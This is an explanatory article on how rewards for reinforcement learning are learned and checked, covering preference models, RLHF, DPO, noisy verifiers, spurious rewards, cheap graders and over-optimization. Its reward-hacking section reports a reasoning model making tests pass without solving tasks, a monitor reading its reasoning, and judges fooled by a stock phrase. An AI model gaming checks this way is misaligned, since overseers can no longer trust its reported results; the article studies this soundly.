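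Compared with a reward only at the end, the verifier's scores made learning about 1.8 times as sample-efficient on a set of robot tasks, and about 1.1 times on maths problems with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Sample efficiency measures how many attempts the learner needs, but not the compute used to run the verifier. When attempts are slow and expensive, as on a physical robot, saving almost half of them could justify a lot of verification. On maths problems, the verifier could easily use more compute than it saves by cutting attempts by roughly 10%.

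## How is a reward learned when the true one is costly?

Suppose the only reliable way to judge an office-cleaning robot is to have someone inspect the office for an hour. Inspecting 10,000 training attempts would take about five years of full-time work, so inspections would have to be rare. A camera that looks for dirt on the floor could score every attempt with almost no work, but its scores would be less faithful because it would miss dirt under the rug.

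A common compromise is to train a reward model on people's judgements of a small share of the attempts and use it to score the rest. The learner then gets a reward for every attempt, but the reward includes the model's errors.

### When only some attempts get a reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, calls this problem *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of rollouts or steps but is evaluated on all of them. The simplest approach is to train only on the rollouts whose reward the agent sees, but this is usually very slow. If the inspector checks 1% of the robot's attempts, the robot learns nothing from the other 99%.

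With a reward model, the robot can also learn from attempts that have no measured reward. The model estimates their reward, and the learner gives less weight to uncertain estimates. These attempts also record which state followed each action, so they can help train a critic or a dynamics model.

The robot could also learn a series of substitutes that are easier to measure. The user's answer to "is the room clean?" may predict the result of a full inspection, and visible dirt may predict the user's answer. The robot also has to learn when these predictions fail. Hiding a mess under the rug improves the user's answer but not the inspection result, so the robot would learn from occasional inspections that this earns no reward. If it can choose which attempts to have inspected, it can pick the ones it would learn most from.

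*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed a first experiment but didn't run it. The experiment would test whether an agent learning to balance a pole could learn nearly as fast with a reward on a random 10% of rollouts as with a reward on all of them.

Designers can also write a reward by hand that is easy to compute, but that takes expert time as well. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, gives the example of Sony's car-racing agent. The designers rewarded it for progress around the track, but it learned to follow opponents that were fast enough instead of risking a collision, so they had to add a reward for overtaking. Mathewson argues that this work can't be repeated for every task in the real world, so agents should learn rewards from human judgements.

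### Turning comparisons into scores

People find it hard to score results consistently. One inspector may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and the same inspector may become stricter over time. Choosing the better of two results is often easier, so many reward models learn from comparisons.

The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, connects comparisons to scores. If the reward model gives two responses the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

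$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

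$$\text{loss}=-\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$$

If the person chose the first response, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores with a gradient proportional to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the person chose the second response, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a gradient proportional to 0.73.

These pushes balance when people choose the first response 73% of the time, because 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.27 × 0.73. The gap between the two scores therefore depends on how often people disagree, even though nobody gave a score. If everyone always chose the first response, the gap would keep growing, so developers need some other limit on the scores.

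Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would predict the same choices as 1.2 and 0.2. The model also assumes that a single ranking can explain people's choices. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen when its members value different things, no set of scores can fit those preferences.

### Robots and video games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this method work with deep neural networks. Three processes ran at the same time:

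1. The policy acted in the environment and learned from the reward model's predictions.
2. A person watched pairs of clips from these attempts, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. The person could also call them equal or say that they couldn't compare them.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far.

The reward model assigned a reward to each step, and a clip's score was the sum of those rewards. The model therefore learned per-step rewards from comparisons of whole clips.

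To allow for careless answers, the researchers assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. If one clip scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is then 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71, and this probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference. They also trained three reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

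Each comparison took a person three to five seconds on average. In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. In seven Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons per game improved substantially on most games but often fell short of agents trained on the true reward. In *Q\*bert*, the agent never learned to beat the first level.

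A learned reward can also be better for training than the true one. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points. People preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the agent that learned from their choices outperformed a standard agent trained on the game's own score. In the robot tasks, training on 1,400 computer-generated comparisons based on the true reward gave slightly better results than training on that reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, much as a critic does.

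The main purpose was to teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the result by eye.

The human comparisons covered less than 1% of the agents' behavior. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing cost about $25, so reducing the number of comparisons further would have saved little.

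Two other experiments tested the design with computer-generated feedback. In the robot tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on exact numerical scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, where the researchers used only the sign of each reward, neither was consistently better. The other experiment trained the reward model only on comparisons of clips from the start of training, and the model didn't learn to evaluate what the policy did later. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly.

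### From clips to chatbots

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) then applied the method to text. People compared summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO trained the summarizing model on the reward model's scores. These steps ran one after another in large batches and could be repeated with new summaries.

OpenAI used the same steps for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a team of about 40 contractors and three sets of prompts:

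| Stage | Prompts | What people provided |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13,000 | An example response |
| Reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing |

The reward model saves labour in the last row, where it can score any number of responses to these prompts without a person reading them.

Ranking several responses at once also saves time. Nine responses form 36 pairs, so one ranking gives 36 comparisons. These aren't independent, since a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A ranking of nine contains at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits of information, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent choices could provide. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

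The policy's reward for response *y* to prompt *x* was

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where *r* is the reward model's score and π_ref is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The second term penalizes responses that have become more probable than they were under π_ref. This keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge, where its scores are more reliable.

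Contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A second group of contractors, who had provided no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

For InstructGPT, a faithful reward is one that agrees with a particular group of people, who often disagreed with each other. Two contractors from the training team agreed 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its labellers and researchers, not human values in general.

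### Written judgements, rubrics and verifiers

Developers now have several alternatives to a reward model that only outputs a score, and some of them need far fewer human comparisons:

| Source of reward | What it measures | Main cost | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Which response people would prefer | Thousands of comparisons | Chat and summaries |
| Model that writes a judgement first | Quality, after written reasoning | Generating text for each judgement | Answers with faults that take some working out |
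| Rubric | How well a response meets each criterion | Experts' time, and a language model to grade each response | Specialist work with criteria that experts can state |
| Verifier | Whether a response passes a fixed check | Writing and running the check | Maths with known answers, code with tests |

A model that writes a judgement first can check for errors before scoring. To avoid generating this text at every update, a developer can have the model judge a fixed set of examples and train a smaller reward model on the results. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, did this without any human comparisons. They prompted language models to reason step by step and then choose which of two moments in a task showed more progress. They trained a reward model on these answers with the Bradley–Terry loss,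 then trained an agent on the reward model's scores.

They tested this on websites, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and a simulated robot arm. This method was the only one of four ways to get a reward from a language model that worked in all of them. Asking for a score directly worked nearly as well on the websites but much worse in NetHack. Language models may therefore be better at comparing than at scoring, as people seem to be. Both methods used step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

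The learned rewards also provided feedback within a rollout. In a small game where an agent needs a key to open a door, the reward model gave credit for picking up the key and for opening the door, so the agent didn't have to reach the goal for feedback.

A *rubric* divides quality into separate criteria. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a model that rewrites questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers used these explanations to define four criteria, such as keeping the question's intent and keeping its names and dates. A language model then gives each new query 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion. If all four had equal weight, a query with 2, 1, 2 and 2 points would score (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875. Before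 training, the researchers checked the language model's scores against expert grades they had set aside.

The final reward combined the rubric with a formula based on how high the right passages ranked in the search results. During GRPO training with eight attempts per question, rewards varied within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a pass/fail reward. Two measures of search quality improved by up to 6% and 6.7%.

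The rubric may not explain all of the improvement, because the search formula also gives finer scores than a pass or a fail. Bansal and colleagues report that every attempt failed in 18% of the pass/fail groups. If that figure describes the same training as the 6.5%, then every attempt passed in about 75% of groups, and the new reward mostly separated good queries from slightly better ones. The test questions had known answers, which the search formula used, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works without known answers.

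When a reliable check exists, a verifier removes the need to learn a reward. Running a program's tests requires no human comparisons and gives the same result every time. But a verifier measures only what its designer chose to check. For example, tests can confirm that a program gives the right outputs, but not that another programmer could understand it.

### Fitting the policy directly to preferences

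If developers already have comparisons, they could skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this with a method known as DPO.

It starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to get a high reward without moving too far from the reference model. If any policy were possible, the best one would be

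$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy makes a response more probable the higher its reward, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing *Z*(*x*) would mean adding up every possible response, which is impractical. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

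The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. Any policy therefore implies a preference between two responses, and DPO trains the policy so that this preference matches people's choices:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_{\text{chosen}}}{\rho_{\text{rejected}}}\right)$$

Here ρ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

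For the two earlier responses, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, and a β of 0.5, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the first response over the second by e^(1/0.5) = 7.4. DPO changes the policy's probabilities without computing the scores. Once the odds have risen 7.4-fold, the policy implies a 0.73 probability that the first response is preferred.

DPO makes training much simpler because it needs no separate reward model or critic, and the policy doesn't have to generate any text during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it was better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text, and it matched or improved on existing methods in summarization and single-turn dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO's form of the reward can represent any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, so in principle leaving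 out the separate reward model loses nothing.

### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, examines why developers of the most capable models still usually train a reward model first instead of training the policy directly on people's comparisons of responses. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and new responses from the policy add no such information. The paper proves that both approaches reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent equivalent functions and training finds the best solution for each.

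In practice, they gave different results. The researchers trained small language models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same human comparisons for both methods. For the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The scores show how often OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to one written by a person:

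| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Reward model, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Reward model, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The reward model improved the smaller DPO model by almost 10 percentage points without any new human judgements. A second pass of ordinary DPO added only 2.5 points, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. Both methods used the DPO loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of training on new summaries ranked by a reward model, but it doesn't show how DPO compares with PPO.

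The paper's explanation is that judging can be simpler than generating. In Sudoku, a short rule can check a finished grid, but filling one in can take a long search. A reward model could learn the rule from a modest number of comparisons between good and bad grids, and the policy could then train on the reward model's scores as often as needed. A policy trained only on the comparisons would have to learn how to fill in grids from the same small dataset.

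This seems to conflict with the fact that the reward model and the policy are often networks of the same size. But large networks tend to need less data to learn a simple function than a complicated one. If the reward model learns a simple rule, the second stage needs to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches all policies.

Judging summaries seems to need a smaller network than writing them. In one experiment, reward models chose the best of up to 25 summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was not clearly better.

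They also predicted that the advantage would disappear when judging was no easier than generating. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan. The reward model raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other, the reward was word overlap with a hidden, human-written summary. Judging well would require knowledge of the hidden summary, which would also be enough to write it. The reward model brought no gain, scoring 0.352, compared with 0.354 for DPO alone.

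Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. In the other test, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help, however hard generation was. The paper also reports evidence against five other explanations, including that reward models can use more data. All these experiments were on summarization, with models of at most 6.9 billion parameters.

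Klissarov and colleagues provide weaker evidence from other tasks. Agents trained on rewards from a language model did as well on websites as GPT-4o did when it chose the actions itself, and better in the other three domains, even though the rewards came from smaller open models. This doesn't fairly compare judging with generating, because those agents practised the tasks and GPT-4o didn't. The language models were also poor at predicting what an action would do, which matters more for choosing actions than for recognizing progress.

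In theory, either DPO or RLHF can do better, depending on the conditions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) studies a case in which quality depends on only *k* of a response's *d* features. With *n* comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to *d*/*n*. A reward model fitted on the assumption that few features matter can reduce this to about *k* log *d*/*n*. If 5 out of 1,000 features matter, *k* log *d* is about 35, so the reward model might need roughly 30 times fewer comparisons than DPO, ignoring constants. But if the reward model can't represent people's true preferences and the policy can represent the best behaviour, DPO can find the best policy, while RLHF may not.

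A reward model is therefore most attractive when human judgements are scarce, new attempts are easy to generate, and quality is easier to recognize than to produce. DPO is a reasonable choice when generating and scoring new responses would take too much compute. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* predicts that reward models will have a larger advantage in long conversations and tasks that need more planning, but its experiments don't test this.

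## How accurate must a reward be?

Verifiers and reward models make mistakes. Random mistakes (noise) average out over many rollouts, but systematic mistakes (bias) don't, so what the mistakes depend on matters more than how many there are.

### Noise and bias in the policy gradient

Timor and colleagues express this difference in two results about REINFORCE. Their Theorem 2 covers reward noise. Suppose each observed reward is the true reward plus a random error that averages zero, has variance σ² and doesn't depend on what the agent did. The average update is then exactly what it would be with the true reward, and its variance is limited by

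$$\text{Var}[\hat g]\le\text{Var}_0+\frac{\sigma^2\,H\,W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Var₀ is the variance without reward noise, *K* is the number of rollouts, *H* is the number of steps in each, and *W* measures how much a single action can change the parameters. The noise therefore adds a term that becomes ten times smaller with ten times as many rollouts.

Proposition 2 covers reward bias. Let *b*(*s*, *a*) be an error that depends on the state and action, and let *B* be the total error that the policy expects to collect in a rollout. The average squared distance between the update and the true gradient is

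$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde g-g\|^2\big]=\frac{\text{Var}[\tilde g^{(1)}]}{K}+\|\nabla_\theta B\|^2$$

where the variance is that of an update from one rollout. Suppose this variance is 100 and the last term is 4. With 10 rollouts the total is 10 + 4 = 14, and with 1,000 it is 0.1 + 4 = 4.1. No number of rollouts brings it below 4, because the learner is accurately following the gradient of the wrong reward.

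The last term contains the gradient of *B*, not *B* itself, so bias misdirects training only when the policy can change how much of it an answer receives. A verifier that gives every answer 0.1 points too many is biased, but this does no harm because the model can't get a larger bonus by answering differently.

Both results are for plain REINFORCE. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards and limits the size of updates, so noise can change its average update.

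### A verifier with two error rates

Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong answer earns 0.1, so the gap between them is 0.7 instead of 1. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the general rule:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R\mid R^*]=(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,R^*+\rho_0$$

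Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a verifier accepts a share ρ₀ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₁ of correct ones. If its errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the average REINFORCE update is 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ times the true one. When the two error rates add up to 0.3, for example, the update is 0.7 times the true one and points in the same direction, so a larger step size can make up for the shrinkage. The direction reverses only if the rates add up to more than 1.

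The same error rates do more damage when correct answers are rare. At a pass rate of 50%, eight in nine accepted answers are correct. At a pass rate of 1%, 0.8% of all answers are correct and accepted, while 9.9% are wrong and accepted, so only about one accepted answer in 13 is correct. The average update still points in the right direction, but the learner needs far more attempts to estimate it.

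Now suppose the verifier's errors depend on length. The model's short answers are correct 50% of the time and its long ones 40%, and half of its wrong answers are long. The verifier still rejects 20% of correct answers, but it now accepts 20% of long wrong answers and no short wrong answers, so it still accepts 10% of wrong answers overall.

| Average reward | Short answers | Long answers | Advantage of short answers |
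|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Errors depend only on correctness | 0.45 | 0.38 | +0.07 |
| Errors favour long answers | 0.40 | 0.44 | −0.04 |

The two imperfect verifiers have the same error rates, but only the second reverses the direction. The second also gets worse during training, because the share of wrong answers it accepts rises from 10% towards 20% as the model moves towards long answers. A correct answer still earns more than a wrong one of the same length, so the model may also improve at the task, but the verifier rewards length whether or not it does.

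A model that tolerates random errors in its reward may not tolerate bias, because training can average out random errors but not bias. A test with random errors therefore doesn't measure how well the model tolerates bias.

### Experiments with random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added errors to a reliable verifier. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. In the main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for all the responses to a prompt, which reverses the sign of each response's advantage. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*p* times the true one, or 0.6 times when *p* is 0.2.

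After training with a clean reward, the average score on 90 other problems, graded without errors, was 0.890. The score was less than 1 percentage point lower with up to 20% of groups inverted, about 2 points lower with 30%, and substantially lower with 40% or more. These losses are uncertain because each setting had only three to six runs. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

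The effect of random errors also depends on their pattern. With an error rate of 10%, the best score during training was 0.891 when the researchers inverted whole groups and 0.854 when they flipped each test result independently, compared with 0.900 for the clean reward. Errors applied to whole groups either keep all the comparisons between a group's responses or reverse all of them, whereas independent flips scramble the order of the responses.

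Some of the apparent tolerance for errors may come from a part of the reward that had none, a 0.25-point penalty for responses without a properly marked block of code. The untrained model scored 0.487, partly because it often reached the length limit before finishing, so some of its improvement could be in format rather than programming.

Plesner and colleagues also trained the model on graduate-level science questions. It answered 54.0% correctly before training, 60.0% after training with a clean reward, and 60.3% after training with the reward inverted for 30% of groups. These are the best scores from single runs, so they can't show small effects of noise.

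The researchers drew new random errors each time the model was given a problem, so the model had no consistent mistake to learn. Real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes.

### Experiments with persistent errors

If an answer key contains a wrong answer, training rewards the same mistake every time the problem is used. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that earlier studies overestimated how well training tolerates wrong answers, because some of the answers those studies treated as wrong were right. They checked a maths dataset that earlier researchers had built from a model's supposedly incorrect answers. Using language models and checks by hand, they removed 16.4% of the data as correct or possibly correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were correct but in an unexpected format.

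Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the 12,769 remaining problems with only wrong answers in the key, scored 8–10% lower on maths tests than a model trained with a clean key. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. When half the answers were wrong, five methods meant to improve on GRPO did about as well as GRPO itself, more than 3% below clean training on the MATH-500 test.

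An untrained copy of the same model produced the wrong answers, so the model being trained could easily repeat them. It received 149% more reward with the wrong answer key than with the clean one but learned less mathematics.

In addition to artificial errors, Zhu and Kang tested mistakes made by people, which developers would actually encounter. They checked 600 questions from a dataset for writing database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original questions gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

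Cai and colleagues made a verifier's errors depend on the format of the answer. It rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. A Qwen maths model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 20.3% on six maths tests before training and 17.6% after, even though a correct answer in any format received a higher average reward than a wrong one. The verifier also accepted wrong answers at twice the rate used in their main experiments, so format alone may not explain the drop.

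A correction that uses only ρ₁ raised the average in this test to 31.9%. When ρ₁ is 0.2, the correction gives every accepted answer a weight of +0.2 and every rejected answer a weight of −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one, so the gap is again 0.7.

These weights are the verifier's reward minus a constant baseline of 0.8, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average REINFORCE update. The benefit over GRPO therefore probably comes from replacing GRPO's way of computing advantages. For example, a group in which every answer fails now produces an update. The correction was among the five methods that didn't help in Zhu and Kang's experiment, so it doesn't work for wrong answer keys in general.

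### Why random rewards raised some scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which contain no information about whether an answer is correct, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that the effect doesn't generalize beyond Qwen models. Olmo2-7B, for example, improved only when the reward was based on the correct answers.

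Qwen models often solve maths problems by writing out a program as part of their reasoning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing such a program from about 65% to over 90%, and that accuracy rose with it. The model could already reason this way, and training made it do so more often.

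*Spurious Rewards* explains how a random reward can consistently reinforce a model's existing habits. GRPO ignores further pushes on a token once its probability has changed by a set fraction, commonly 20%, since the responses were sampled. A token with a probability of 0.9 would hit the lower limit at 0.72, but it can never hit the upper limit, which would be 1.08. GRPO therefore ignores some of the random downward pushes on this token but none of the upward ones, so the token tends to become more probable. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both of its limits, 0.08 and 0.12, so random pushes don't favour it in this way. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that random rewards with this limit mainly change how varied the model's choices are.

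Another possible explanation is that the model had memorized test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to *contamination*, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model for shortcuts that retrieve memorized answers. However, the paper counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorized, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

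The gains also look large because the starting score was low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* found a prompt that raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that reinforcement learning should at least beat improvements that need no training, such as showing the model a few examples.

When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the answer key, the trained model scored 6.7–27.8% below the untrained one. A random answer key differs from a coin flip because it rewards one particular wrong answer instead of treating all answers alike. Neither experiment shows that accurate rewards are unnecessary. A spurious reward can bring out a useful habit the model already has, but it gives no information about which habits are useful.

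### The cheap-verifier study

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues asked whether a cheap language model can replace an expensive one as the rubric grader during training. All four authors work at Handshake AI, and one is also at ETH Zurich. Handshake AI supplies expert data to AI developers and could benefit if rubric-based training is affordable.

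The researchers screened 52 language models as graders and selected 12 to use in training. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical tasks, and only the 8-billion-parameter model on finance and legal tasks. They used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and no effective penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training took more than 11,000 GPU-hours. Not every grader has a result for every model and subject, partly because some runs didn't finish.

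Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as reference graders. Each cheap grader was assessed by how well it agreed with them, and they also scored the trained policies. All three gave the same verdict on 81.5% of sampled criteria. Two people checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors, though 50 is too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

These are some of the results on the harder medical tasks. The agreement measure, F1, combines how often a grader's approvals are right with how many of the satisfied criteria it approves:

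| Grader used in training | Agreement (F1) | Score of 8-billion policy | Score of 1.7-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Overall agreement with the reference graders helped to identify the worst grader, but it wasn't a reliable way to find the best. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference graders equally well, yet the larger policy's score doubled with Gemma 4 26B as the grader and halved with Qwen3 8B. The collapsed runs with Qwen3 8B remain unexplained. With LFM2 24B as the grader, the smallest policy's responses shrank from an average of 808 tokens to about one.

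This is possible because F1 counts all criteria equally and ignores which responses benefit from an error. GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt, so a grader that is equally too strict with all of them may do little harm, but one that is lenient towards a particular kind of response can change which response scores highest.

Averaged over the three subjects, Gemma 4 26B cut the cost of grading by 98.8%. Policies trained with Gemma scored 0.010 below those trained with the best grader, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score, and captured 95% of the available improvement over no training. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Opus. Most of the saving came from lower prices per token, and some from having Gemma grade up to three criteria at once.

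The saving is relative to the expensive reference graders, but the gap of 0.010 is relative to the best grader used in training. The researchers didn't train a policy with a reference grader because it would have cost too much, so we don't know how much better such a policy would be. They picked Gemma after seeing the training results, and a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse. For instance, the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy saved 99.7% but had an average gap of 0.027. On the mixed set of medical tasks, it achieved only 46% of the available improvement.

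The study had no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences between graders could be due to chance. The graders and the reference models may also share biases, such as favoring long answers, which this design wouldn't detect. With every grader used on the finance and legal tasks, the average response grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. Plesner and colleagues say they can't tell whether the longer responses were more useful or just better at earning points.

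### Over-optimization of a learned reward

Even very rare mistakes in a reward model can dominate training. Suppose one response in 1,000 gets a mistaken score higher than any correctly scored response can get. On a test of random responses, the reward model would be 99.9% accurate. If a developer generates ten responses and keeps the one with the highest score, it will be a mistakenly scored response 1% of the time. With 1,000 responses, this happens 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning also selects for high scores, so more training makes responses with mistakenly high scores more common, which is called *over-optimization*.

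Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let a large reward model play the part of the human judge and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. They then optimized policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one. The learned score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score roughly followed

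$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model, which measures how far training has moved it. α describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors catch up.

With an α of 1 and a β of 0.4, for example, the true score peaks at 1.8 when *d* is about 4.5. It falls to 0.8 when *d* is 10 and drops below its starting level once *d* passes about 12. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally allowed a higher true score. The "true" judge in these experiments was also a model, so the curves show how the gap between two models grows, not how people's opinions change.

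More recent verifiers can show the same pattern. In a coding study, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 0.871 and hardly fell. Both judges recognized over 90% of passing tests, but a smaller share of the 4-billion judge's approvals were correct. This may be partly because the policy trained with it was weaker, since mistaken approvals make up a larger share when fewer programs are correct. The results are consistent with over-optimization but don't prove it, because each comes from one run and the judge's rewards and the true scores were measured on different problems.

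### Reward hacking during training

Some policies earn reward by bypassing the check. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a reasoning model that, while training on programming tasks, found ways to make the tests count as passed without solving the problem. A second language model that read the first model's reasoning caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions.

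Language-model judges can have weaknesses that are just as easy to exploit. Cai and colleagues cite research in which such judges accepted 35–67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase promising step-by-step reasoning. A policy could learn to use such a phrase within a few updates. It could not exploit a verifier's random errors in this way, because no behaviour triggers them.

### What the remedies achieve

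The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model, as in InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from that model, the penalty raised the learned score but didn't measurably improve the true score. Its effect was much like stopping training early. Stopping early can prevent the true score from collapsing, but the developer needs some trusted measure to know when to stop.

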